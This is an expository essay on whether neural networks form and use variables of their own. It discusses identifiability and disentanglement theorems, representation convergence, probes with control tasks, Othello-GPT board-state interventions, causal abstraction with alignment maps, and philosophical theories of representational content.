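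An alternative set of variables is permitted only if the change from the original variables is invertible. A pendulum's kinetic and potential energies do not meet this condition, although Chen and colleagues suggest that they could replace its angle and angular velocity. Both energies are the same whether the arm is to the left or the right, and whether it is moving left or right, so four different states share one pair of energies. Nobody could tell from the energies alone where the arm will be next.

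### A theorem about disentanglement

Machine learning researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one underlying factor, such as the ball's size, changes only one learned variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone.

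Their theorem states that for any set of two or more independent hidden variables z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere (formally, all the partial derivatives of f are non-zero). Data generated from z can then be identical to data generated from f(z), but a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help to distinguish the two cases.

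The theorem covers arbitrary data, however, and real data might have structure that leads training to the right answer. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 variational autoencoders, which combine reconstruction with a penalty like SciNet's. They used six versions with different penalties, each at six strengths, on seven sets of images and from 50 random seeds (the numbers that determine a network's starting weights). The images showed simple shapes, cars and toys, and the team knew the true factors behind them, so it could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

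On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with bad settings and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with good settings and an unlucky seed.

Good runs were also hard to identify. The team chose the settings that scored best for one random seed and compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. When the images and the measure stayed the same, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed too. Quantities that can be computed without knowing the true factors, such as the reconstruction error, were also unreliable guides. Somebody studying flames or lava lamps would have only these quantities to use, because nobody knows the true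 factors in those systems.

The experiment covered six methods from 2017 and 2018 and mostly toy images, so other methods might do better. The theorem is not limited to those methods or images, and it affects how to interpret SciNet's separate neurons for the spring constant and the damping factor. Some mixtures of the two quantities are just as independent as the quantities themselves, so independence alone cannot have separated them. Some other feature of the network, the task or the training must have done so.

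### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Hidden variables are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions together determine them, apart from a stated class of harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. The data alone are not enough, so work on identifiability consists largely of finding assumptions that make the variables identifiable.

Labeling the ball pictures can be enough to rule out the rotation. Suppose each picture is labeled "indoors" or "outdoors", and the brightness z₂ has a variance of 4 outdoors instead of 1. The covariance of u and v is still zero indoors, but it is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 outdoors, so only size and brightness are independent in both places.

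Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner turned this idea into a theorem for non-linear mixing. It assumes the following:

- The observations are x = f(s), where s contains n hidden sources and f is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The researcher also observes an auxiliary variable c, such as a label. For any fixed value of c, the sources are independent and have smooth densities.
- At least 2n + 1 values of c affect the sources in sufficiently different ways. To check this, one takes the first and second derivatives of each source's log density, which gives a list of 2n numbers for every value of c. Subtracting the list for one value from the lists for the 2n others has to give linearly independent results.
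- A network that can approximate any function learns to distinguish real pairs (x, c) from pairs with a shuffled c. Its hidden map is invertible and smooth, with a smooth inverse.
- The amount of data is unlimited.

Each hidden unit is then an invertible function of exactly one source. A unit might store the cube of the ball's size, for example, but it could not mix size with brightness.

For two sources, the theorem requires five values of c, so "indoors" and "outdoors" are too few. The theorem also excludes normal variables whose mean and variance change with c. In such cases a linear mixing can remain, which another method would have to resolve. The auxiliary variable can be a label, the past of a time series, or the time itself, so time structure can help. The theorem still does not cover the pendulum, because its angle and angular velocity are not separate sources with histories of their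 own.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) applies the same idea to variational autoencoders. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the conditions for that guarantee, including infinite data, an infinitely flexible network and training that reaches the best possible solution. No real training run meets these conditions, so the theorem can make a result more credible but doesn't prove it correct.

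Other approaches do not need the auxiliary variable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes that the mixing is sparse, which means roughly that each source may affect only some of the observations. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the hidden variables follow a mixture of simpler distributions, as they might if the data came from several distinct groups.

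Causal representation learning looks for hidden variables that also support claims about the effects of interventions. If a drug raises z₁ by 2 and leaves z₂ alone, then in the rotated description it raises u by 1.41 and lowers v by 1.41. Researchers who assume that each intervention directly changes only a few of the true variables therefore have a reason to prefer z₁ and z₂. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) uses this approach to study cells. However, a drug may act on two processes at once, and the assumption would then favour the wrong variables.

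Researchers are still proposing new assumptions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proposes the principle in its title as a basis for identifiable representations, and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proposes functional orthogonality. Whichever assumption is used, there is only as much reason to believe in the recovered variables as there is to believe the assumption.

### What every permitted change preserves

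If h and its inverse are continuous, some features of a latent space do not depend on the choice of variables, the most basic being the number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues make this point about their estimates, and it explains why restarting the program changed the variables but not how many there were.

A change of variables also preserves the overall shape, or topology, of the set of possible states. If a pendulum swings hard enough to go over the top, its angle runs through 360 degrees and returns to where it began, so its possible states form a cylinder. New variables may stretch or bend the cylinder, but they cannot remove the loop around it.

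Conserved quantities are only partly preserved when the variables change. If the pendulum's energy stays constant, the corresponding function of the new variables does too, although its formula may be different. The square or logarithm of the energy would also be constant, so the grouping of states by equal energy is preserved, but not the number assigned to each state.

If a change of variables h and its inverse are both smooth, h preserves equilibria and the frequencies of small oscillations around them. This is why Huang and colleagues could find the pendulum's resting position and natural frequency without recovering its angle. Near equilibrium, a matrix J gives the rates of change, and the change of variables turns J into PJP⁻¹ for some invertible matrix P. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, which determine the frequencies.

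The premise that networks form variables nobody gave them is compatible with this non-uniqueness, because each trained network computes one particular set of quantities, even if another network could have done the same job with different ones. Non-uniqueness does threaten the stronger claim that the network has discovered a certain quantity, such as the angle θ. If u and v fit the data equally well, finding θ in one network may reflect an accident of its training. The claim that the network has captured a two-dimensional system with a certain equilibrium and frequency is much safer, but it is less informative because very different systems can share all of these features. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem for Bertrand Russell in 1928.

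### The comparison with coordinates in physics

Defenders of machine-generated variables can reply that physicists also choose among different variables for the same data. Physicists describe a planet's position with x and y or with a distance and an angle, whichever is more convenient, and nobody concludes that they don't understand orbits. They treat the choice of coordinates as a convention and look for a theory's content in what stays the same when the coordinates change.

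The reply works well against the demand that a network use textbook variables, because a network that stores u and v has lost no information about the pendulum and its predictions are just as good. It works less well as a defence of arbitrary scrambling, because physicists can translate between their coordinates and measure at least some of them directly. With an unfamiliar system, nobody can write down the function that maps the neural state variables to anything measurable except the pictures themselves.

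Physics also allows less freedom than the reply suggests. If we recorded the cube of every mass, bodies of 1 and 2 kilograms would have the values 1 and 8, but gluing them together would produce a body with the value 27 rather than 9. Ordinary masses add up, and among continuous scales only those proportional to ordinary mass have this property. Using a quantity in many different situations thus narrows the choice of scale, and in the case of mass it leaves only the unit to be chosen.

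The solar system network of Lemos and colleagues had a constraint of this sort. If two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, the ratio of their accelerations fixes the ratio of their masses, so once the Sun's mass was set to 1, the other masses could not be rescaled freely. A network trained on data from one pendulum has no such constraint. The comparison with physics is therefore strongest for networks that must use the same hidden variables for many tasks.

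### Whether separately trained networks agree

If many tasks narrow the choice of representation, large networks trained on varied data might end up with similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that this is happening, and that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

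Huh and colleagues also prove a result about networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations close together in time from random pairs. In the ideal case, the similarity of two hidden representations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one picture and one sentence, and each captured the event completely, these frequencies would be the same for pictures and sentences, and so would the similarities. They acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't meet this condition.

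Their main experiments measured which items a network places near each other. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language network, and counted the overlap. Language networks that predicted text better overlapped more with the vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more. But the overlap between vision and language reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

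Convergence in this sense means that two networks represent the same things as similar. Even a perfect score would not show that they had the same individual variables, because rotating a latent space leaves all distances in it unchanged. One network could store the ball's size and brightness, and the other u and v.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, observed that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance, because they have more dimensions and offer more pairs of layers to choose the best match from. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much agreement remained. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a global measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. They concluded that networks increasingly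 agree on which items are close, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether vision and language networks place the same items close together. With only 1,024 items, an image of a car may have no close match, so both networks pick items that are only vaguely similar. When the search covered 15 million items, the overlap between their neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in equally large collections, so the size of the collection doesn't fully explain the fall. Vision and language networks seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. The newest language models also overlapped with vision networks less than the earlier trend predicted from their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

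*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that some global structure does converge. It compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items, and found growing agreement on the links but much less on their lengths. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculated that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local one. It also compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching pair, and found that the global trend that Gröger and colleagues had largely removed kept its direction. Whether networks converge globally therefore remains open.

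Shi and colleagues also tested directly what leads two networks to learn the same representation. They trained pairs of linear autoencoders, for which many different codes are equally good. With plain training, the distances in the two codes did not match for any of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size. When they added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the distances matched reliably with 4,096 or more examples, though the codes could still differ by a rotation. Both cases used the same kind of data, so the difference came from the training procedure.

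*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some evidence of convergence beyond images and text, in networks that predict how an environment will change, with limits that depend on their architecture. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the overall evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

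Even if networks agreed, their agreement would not show that the shared representation matches reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that this interpretation risks mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation. Networks trained on the same internet data share its accidental patterns as well as its regularities. If most photographs and descriptions of cows include grass, a vision network and a language network may both place cows close to meadows, and their agreement would be evidence about what people photograph and write about.

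## Information a network contains and information it uses

The second premise of the argument is that networks use the variables they form. The design of some networks described so far shows that they do. SciNet's decoder, for example, received information about the pendulum's spring and damping only through its latent neurons, so it must have used them to make accurate predictions. But most networks have no such bottleneck. Their hidden layers can have thousands of units, and some of the information in them may never affect the output.

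The XOR network can illustrate this if we add a third hidden unit that copies the first input, and give it a weight of zero in the output:

h₃ = ReLU(x₁)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 0 × h₃)

The weakest claim researchers can make about a quantity and a hidden layer is that the quantity is decodable, meaning that some function of the hidden representation gives its value. A stronger claim is that a simple function is enough, usually a weighted sum of the units' activities. Premise 2 needs the further claim that the network's output depends on the state that carries the quantity.

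The input layer has enough information to determine whether exactly one input is on, but only the hidden layer gives the answer as a weighted sum, h₁ − 2h₂. The value of x₁ is just as easy to read from h₃. But if we switch h₃ from 0 to 1 by hand, the output stays the same, whereas switching h₂ from 0 to 1 for the input (0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0. Someone who only read the hidden layer's values couldn't tell that the network uses h₂ but not h₃.

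### Training a probe

In larger networks nobody can find a quantity by looking at the numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the quantity from the hidden representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation network carries information about the language of the input. A researcher labels sentences as English or French, runs them through the network and records the layer's activity for each one. The probe learns to predict the label from the activity, while the network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activities and classifies the sentence as French if the sum is above a threshold. The researcher tests the probe on sentences not used in training.

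Suppose a probe attached to a hidden layer can tell English sentences from French ones 97% of the time. This alone proves little, because a probe attached to the raw sentences could also tell them apart. If the hidden layer preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can compute anything the input determines. The probe, rather than the network, may therefore be working out which language a sentence is in.

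A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the quantity of interest. Yetman discusses an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a language model's hidden representations to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate on statements like those in the training data. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, for some probes to below chance, so they had apparently not found anything that tracked truth in general. Yetman replies that a successful probe still shows that the layer carries some information correlated with truth. This is right, but it is a much weaker finding than a representation that tracks truth in general. A probe's failure is even harder to interpret, because another kind of probe might succeed.

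### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn without using information from the network. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, choosing from 45 tags. The hidden representations came from the language model ELMo.

For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be a preposition in every sentence, and "quickly" a plural noun. ELMo could not have learned these tags from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They then defined:

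selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could also memorize nearly all of the random tags. It might have learned the real tags in much the same way, by recognizing each word and storing its usual tag. That explanation is less plausible for the linear probe. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which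 helps the probe memorize their tags.

A high score on the control task may not be due to the probe alone, because the random tags depend on which word is present, and hidden representations usually carry that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. Selectivity is therefore best treated as a property of the probe and the representation together.

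Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, leaving position as the only clue. The real probes beat this control in all 50 main comparisons.

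None of these controls would show that the unit h₃ is idle. A linear probe recovers x₁ from h₃ perfectly, and in a larger network the probe would probably also be highly selective, but the output still would not depend on h₃.

### Untrained networks

Another useful comparison is with a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Random weights scramble the input but usually preserve much of its information, so a probe on an untrained network often beats chance. Only the improvement over this baseline can be a result of training.

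The same check matters for sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to look for variables without choosing them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct another network's hidden representations. Its hidden layer is much wider than its input, but only a few units may be active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will then respond to one recognizable thing, such as legal language or the names of rivers. There are too many units to inspect by hand, so a language model writes a description of the text that activates each one. Researchers score each description by how well a language model can use it to pick out the words that activate the unit in other text.

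Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of them with random weights. (Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network.) In many settings, units from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in large networks. The scores dropped to near chance when the team replaced the vector that represents each word with new random numbers every time the word appeared. A consistent vector for each word seems to be enough to produce units that are easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing.

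Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder units from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words than units from random networks, which tended to respond to one word or a few. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. A unit that is active only on "river" repeats the input, which makes it easy to describe and gives it a high interpretability score. Such scores are therefore poor evidence that a network has generated a variable of its own, let alone that it uses one.

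### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to show that a network uses such a variable involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so the colours on the board depend on the whole course of the game.

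Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of its eight layers produces a hidden representation of 512 numbers for every move. The network's only input was a sequence of symbols such as F5 and D6, each naming one of the 60 squares where players can place discs. It never received the rules, a picture of the board, or the information that F5 is next to F6. One version trained on roughly 112,000 championship games, and another on 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves.

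On new Othello games, the version trained on synthetic games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another version on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. Yetman argues that a look-up table could not do this, since many of the test sequences had no counterpart in the training data. The result makes simple memorization very unlikely, but it does not show what the network does instead.

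Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rates they found in any layer. Always predicting "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

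The linear probes did only a little better on trained networks than on the untrained one. The probe with a hidden layer did far better, but only on the trained networks. If this probe could work out the board from any record of the moves, it should also have succeeded on the untrained network, which preserves much of that record. Training might still have put the record into a more convenient form and left the rest of the calculation to the probe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board.

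### Changing the board inside the network

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling case and compares the probe result to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current game. The natural conclusion is that whoever is calling out the moves relies on the grid. One could confirm this by moving a seed and listening for a change in the next call.

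Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its representation of the board by editing that representation. They picked a position and a square, say E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the network's hidden activity until the probe classified the disc as black. They used gradient descent, as in training, but changed the activity instead of the weights. Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in each layer that followed. If the network uses this representation of the board, the moves it predicts should be legal on the edited board, even where they are illegal in the actual game.

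The test consisted of 1,000 edits. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, the team took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them, so one wrong prediction counted as two errors. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions from before the edit averaged 2.68 errors, and its predictions after the edit averaged 0.12, or about one wrong prediction in every 17 boards.

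In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because the network cannot have stored a list of legal moves for a board that appears in no training game. The later layers seem to work out which moves are legal from whatever board the hidden representation contains.

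### "Mine or yours" instead of "black or white"

The linear probes turned out to have failed because of the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but trained their probes to classify each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of the squares correctly in the best layer, compared with at most 75% using "black" and "white".

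The reason is the XOR problem again. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Even if the hidden layer carries both in a simple form, a probe needs its own hidden layer to combine them into black and white. The original probe therefore supplied part of the answer by translating into fixed colours, which the network doesn't need to do because the rules are the same for both players.

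Editing also became simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector, taken from the linear probe, to the hidden representation in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Another vector could erase a disc, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these linear probes with baseline probes that receive only the placement of discs and ignore all the flips. For black and white, the baseline probe classified 76.8% of squares correctly, slightly more than the 74.5% for a linear probe of the hidden representation. For "mine" and "theirs", the baseline probe reached 80.8% and the probe of the hidden representation 98.6%. Closing that gap of almost 18 points requires working through the flips. A linear probe cannot do this by itself, so the network must have done it.

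Whether a representation counts as simple depends on the quantity one is looking for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravitational forces and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law. When a linear probe fails, the researcher may therefore only have been looking for the wrong variable.

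The network's dependence on its board representation varies over the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the full set of correct moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may have a shortcut for finding them. However, editing the network's board representation still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Most likely, the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, and the board state contributes to the output even when it isn't strictly necessary.

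### Later tests of the Othello result

The finding holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found a linearly readable board even in a single-layer transformer.

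The training data matter a great deal, though. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether Othello networks treat different openings alike when they lead to the same board, as they should if the board determines their predictions. The network trained on championship games failed this test for most pairs of openings. The researchers also forced the networks to make moves other than the ones they would have chosen. The network trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly, but the championship network failed immediately. Li and colleagues' best probe of their championship network misclassified 9.4% of squares, or about six per board, which had already suggested that its representation of the board was much less reliable than the synthetic network's. Probe accuracy of about 90% is therefore compatible with a network that fails when a game includes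 unusual moves.

Other work examines what a successful edit shows. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on several variants of Othello. A probe for the classic game could edit the network's representation of the board in another variant nearly as well as that variant's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit shows that a direction overlaps with something the network uses, but other directions might work just as well. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure shared by the probes for different squares and tests it by adding edit vectors together to change several squares at once.

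### Swapping states to test for an algorithm

An edit to one square tests whether a single quantity matters. Researchers often want to make the larger claim that a network carries out a specific algorithm, including its intermediate steps. Causal abstraction, a framework for testing such claims, compares the effects of changing a variable in the algorithm with the effects of changing the corresponding hidden state in the network.

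Suppose a network receives four symbols and has to answer "yes" if the first pair and the second pair either both match or both differ. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables:

v₁ = whether the first pair matches

v₂ = whether the second pair matches

and answers "yes" if v₁ = v₂. For the input (A, A, B, B), both variables are true and the answer is "yes". For (C, D, E, E), v₁ is false. If we take this value of v₁ and insert it into the calculation for (A, A, B, B), the algorithm's answer becomes "no".

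To test whether the network works this way, researchers run it on both inputs. They copy the part of the hidden representation that supposedly carries v₁ from the second run into the first, then run the remaining layers. The network should now answer "no" as well. The share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The researchers must first decide which part of the hidden representation corresponds to v₁. That part may be spread over many units, so they apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, that rewrites the hidden representation in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then use the inverse function to return to the original coordinates. A widely used method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues trains the alignment map to make the swaps succeed, usually allowing only rotations and similar linear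 transformations.

### Why an unrestricted alignment proves nothing

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, the test is trivial. Their theorem states that any algorithm for a task matches any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are
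- every layer gives different inputs different hidden representations
- in every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that would produce it
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm
- the network solves the task.

This is enough, roughly, because an alignment map could contain a complete list of inputs and their hidden representations. The map could then be used to identify the input from the hidden state and label it with the values the algorithm's variables would take. After a swap, the inverse map can return a hidden state from which the rest of the network will produce the answer the algorithm requires, since such a state exists by assumption. The swaps then succeed every time, whatever the network does between input and output.

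The XOR network does not satisfy the second condition, because its hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). So no alignment map could make its original two hidden units match an algorithm that stores x₁ as an intermediate step. But large language models probably lose very little information about their inputs, so the condition is realistic for them.

A theorem about all possible maps might not matter in practice if training never found the bad ones, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps. They found that these maps can match networks that have learned nothing. On the task with two pairs, a non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. A second task used sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a ball. Ben gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Ana". The algorithm's intermediate variable was the order of the names.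 Only the two larger of the four language models had learned this task, but the non-linear map achieved perfect accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. These cases go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

More powerful maps also erase distinctions that seemed informative. With linear maps, the variables in the task with two pairs were much harder to manipulate in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. This difference seemed to show where the network computes them, but it disappeared when the maps were non-linear.

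### Restrictions on the alignment map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, and some evidence supports this. As the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested was trained, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, whereas a powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. But they could not give a principled reason to prefer linear maps. Even a linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model was on the task, which suggests that the map itself had learned some of the task.

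Some networks store information in a non-linear form. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, have learned to repeat sequences using clearly non-linear "onion" representations, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). The paper adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model. Linearity is therefore a more reasonable working assumption for language models than for networks in general, though even in language models it risks missing non-linear variables.

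Another option is to measure how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex and give more credit to simple maps. This resembles the choice between linear and more flexible probes, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has a principled rule for weighing accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

Testing the map on new kinds of input seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than a general variable for their order. Their other experiments also used new test examples, but these were more like the training data, so a routine held-out test is not always demanding enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it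 from limited data and apply it to cases unlike those in the data.

### What would establish that a network uses a variable

A convincing case for premise 2 needs a control, an intervention and an alignment map that the researchers limited in advance. The control has to rule out the probe or the raw input as the source of the answer. Depending on the case, it might use random labels, an untrained network, or a simpler quantity such as disc placement without flips.

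The intervention should change the output in the particular way that corresponds to the variable's new value, as when Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. A change in output is not enough by itself, since almost any damage to a hidden layer could cause one. Researchers have to limit how powerful the alignment map can be before they look for a match, because if they keep trying more powerful maps, they can expect to find a match eventually, whether or not the network uses the variable. They should also specify which new kinds of input the map has to handle.

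The version of Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games nearly meets this standard. The board state was neither an input nor a training label, so it counts as a machine-generated variable. Linear probes recover it far better than disc placement alone would allow, and adding a single vector to the hidden representation changes the moves as predicted. Nanda and colleagues chose the labels "mine" and "yours" after "black" and "white" had failed. This gave them some freedom to fit the data, but not much, because the same relabelling applies to every square and every game. Li and colleagues' edits on unreachable boards, made with the more flexible probe, extend the evidence to positions that the network could not have encountered in training. For the version trained on championship games, the evidence supports only a partial and unreliable representation of the board.

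## When an internal state is about something in the world

Experiments can show that a network uses an internal state without showing that the state is about anything. Premise 3 of the argument requires the state to be about the target system. Philosophers usually expect such a state to be capable of being wrong, as a map is when it shows a bridge that does not exist. They also expect it to be about something in particular, even if it is correlated with many other things.

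Correlation with something in the world is not enough to make an internal state about that thing. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works as well as about the streets, but it is not a map of the ink. Correlation also runs in both directions, so the streets carry as much information about the map as the map carries about them, but they do not represent the map.

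### A unit that responds to wolves and snow

Suppose a network learns to tell wolves from dogs using 100 photographs. Snow appears in 48 of the 50 wolf photographs and two of the 50 dog photographs. One hidden unit is on if the photograph shows a wolf, snow or both, and the network answers "wolf" whenever the unit is on. It gets 98 photographs right and mislabels the two dogs in snow. The table shows how well a probe could do given only this unit's activity.

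| What the probe predicts | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Whether there is a wolf | 98 |
| Whether there is snow | 98 |
| Whether there is a wolf or snow | 100 |

It is unclear whether the unit is mistaken when it activates for a dog in snow. If it is about wolves, it is mistaken. If it is about snow, it is correct, and the error lies in the step from snow to the answer "wolf". If it is about "a wolf or snow", it is also correct, and it could not be wrong about any of the photographs.

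*The Concept of Representation in ML* gives the example of a horse in poor light triggering the brain activity that dogs normally cause. A theory of content has to explain why this activity wrongly represents the horse as a dog, rather than correctly representing it as "a dog or a horse in poor light". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

### Causal theories

According to the simplest causal theories, a state is about whatever causes it, or whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing something means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

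The philosopher Fred Dretske defined information so that a state can carry the information that there is a wolf only if there is one. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. The wolf unit would be about "a wolf or snow", the only description in the table that is true whenever the unit is on. A looser definition, which requires only that the unit's activity make a wolf more likely, allows for error but applies equally to snow. The light reflected from the scene and the pixels in the photograph also help to cause the unit's activity, so a causal theory has to explain why the unit is not about them.

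Neuroscientists face this problem in practice. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes a long debate about a brain region that responds strongly to human faces. People are also experts at recognizing faces, so the region might respond to expertise. One study found that it was active when car experts looked at cars and birdwatchers looked at birds. Researchers can fit a statistical model to estimate how much each correlated feature contributes to the activity on its own, but the true feature might be one that nobody included.

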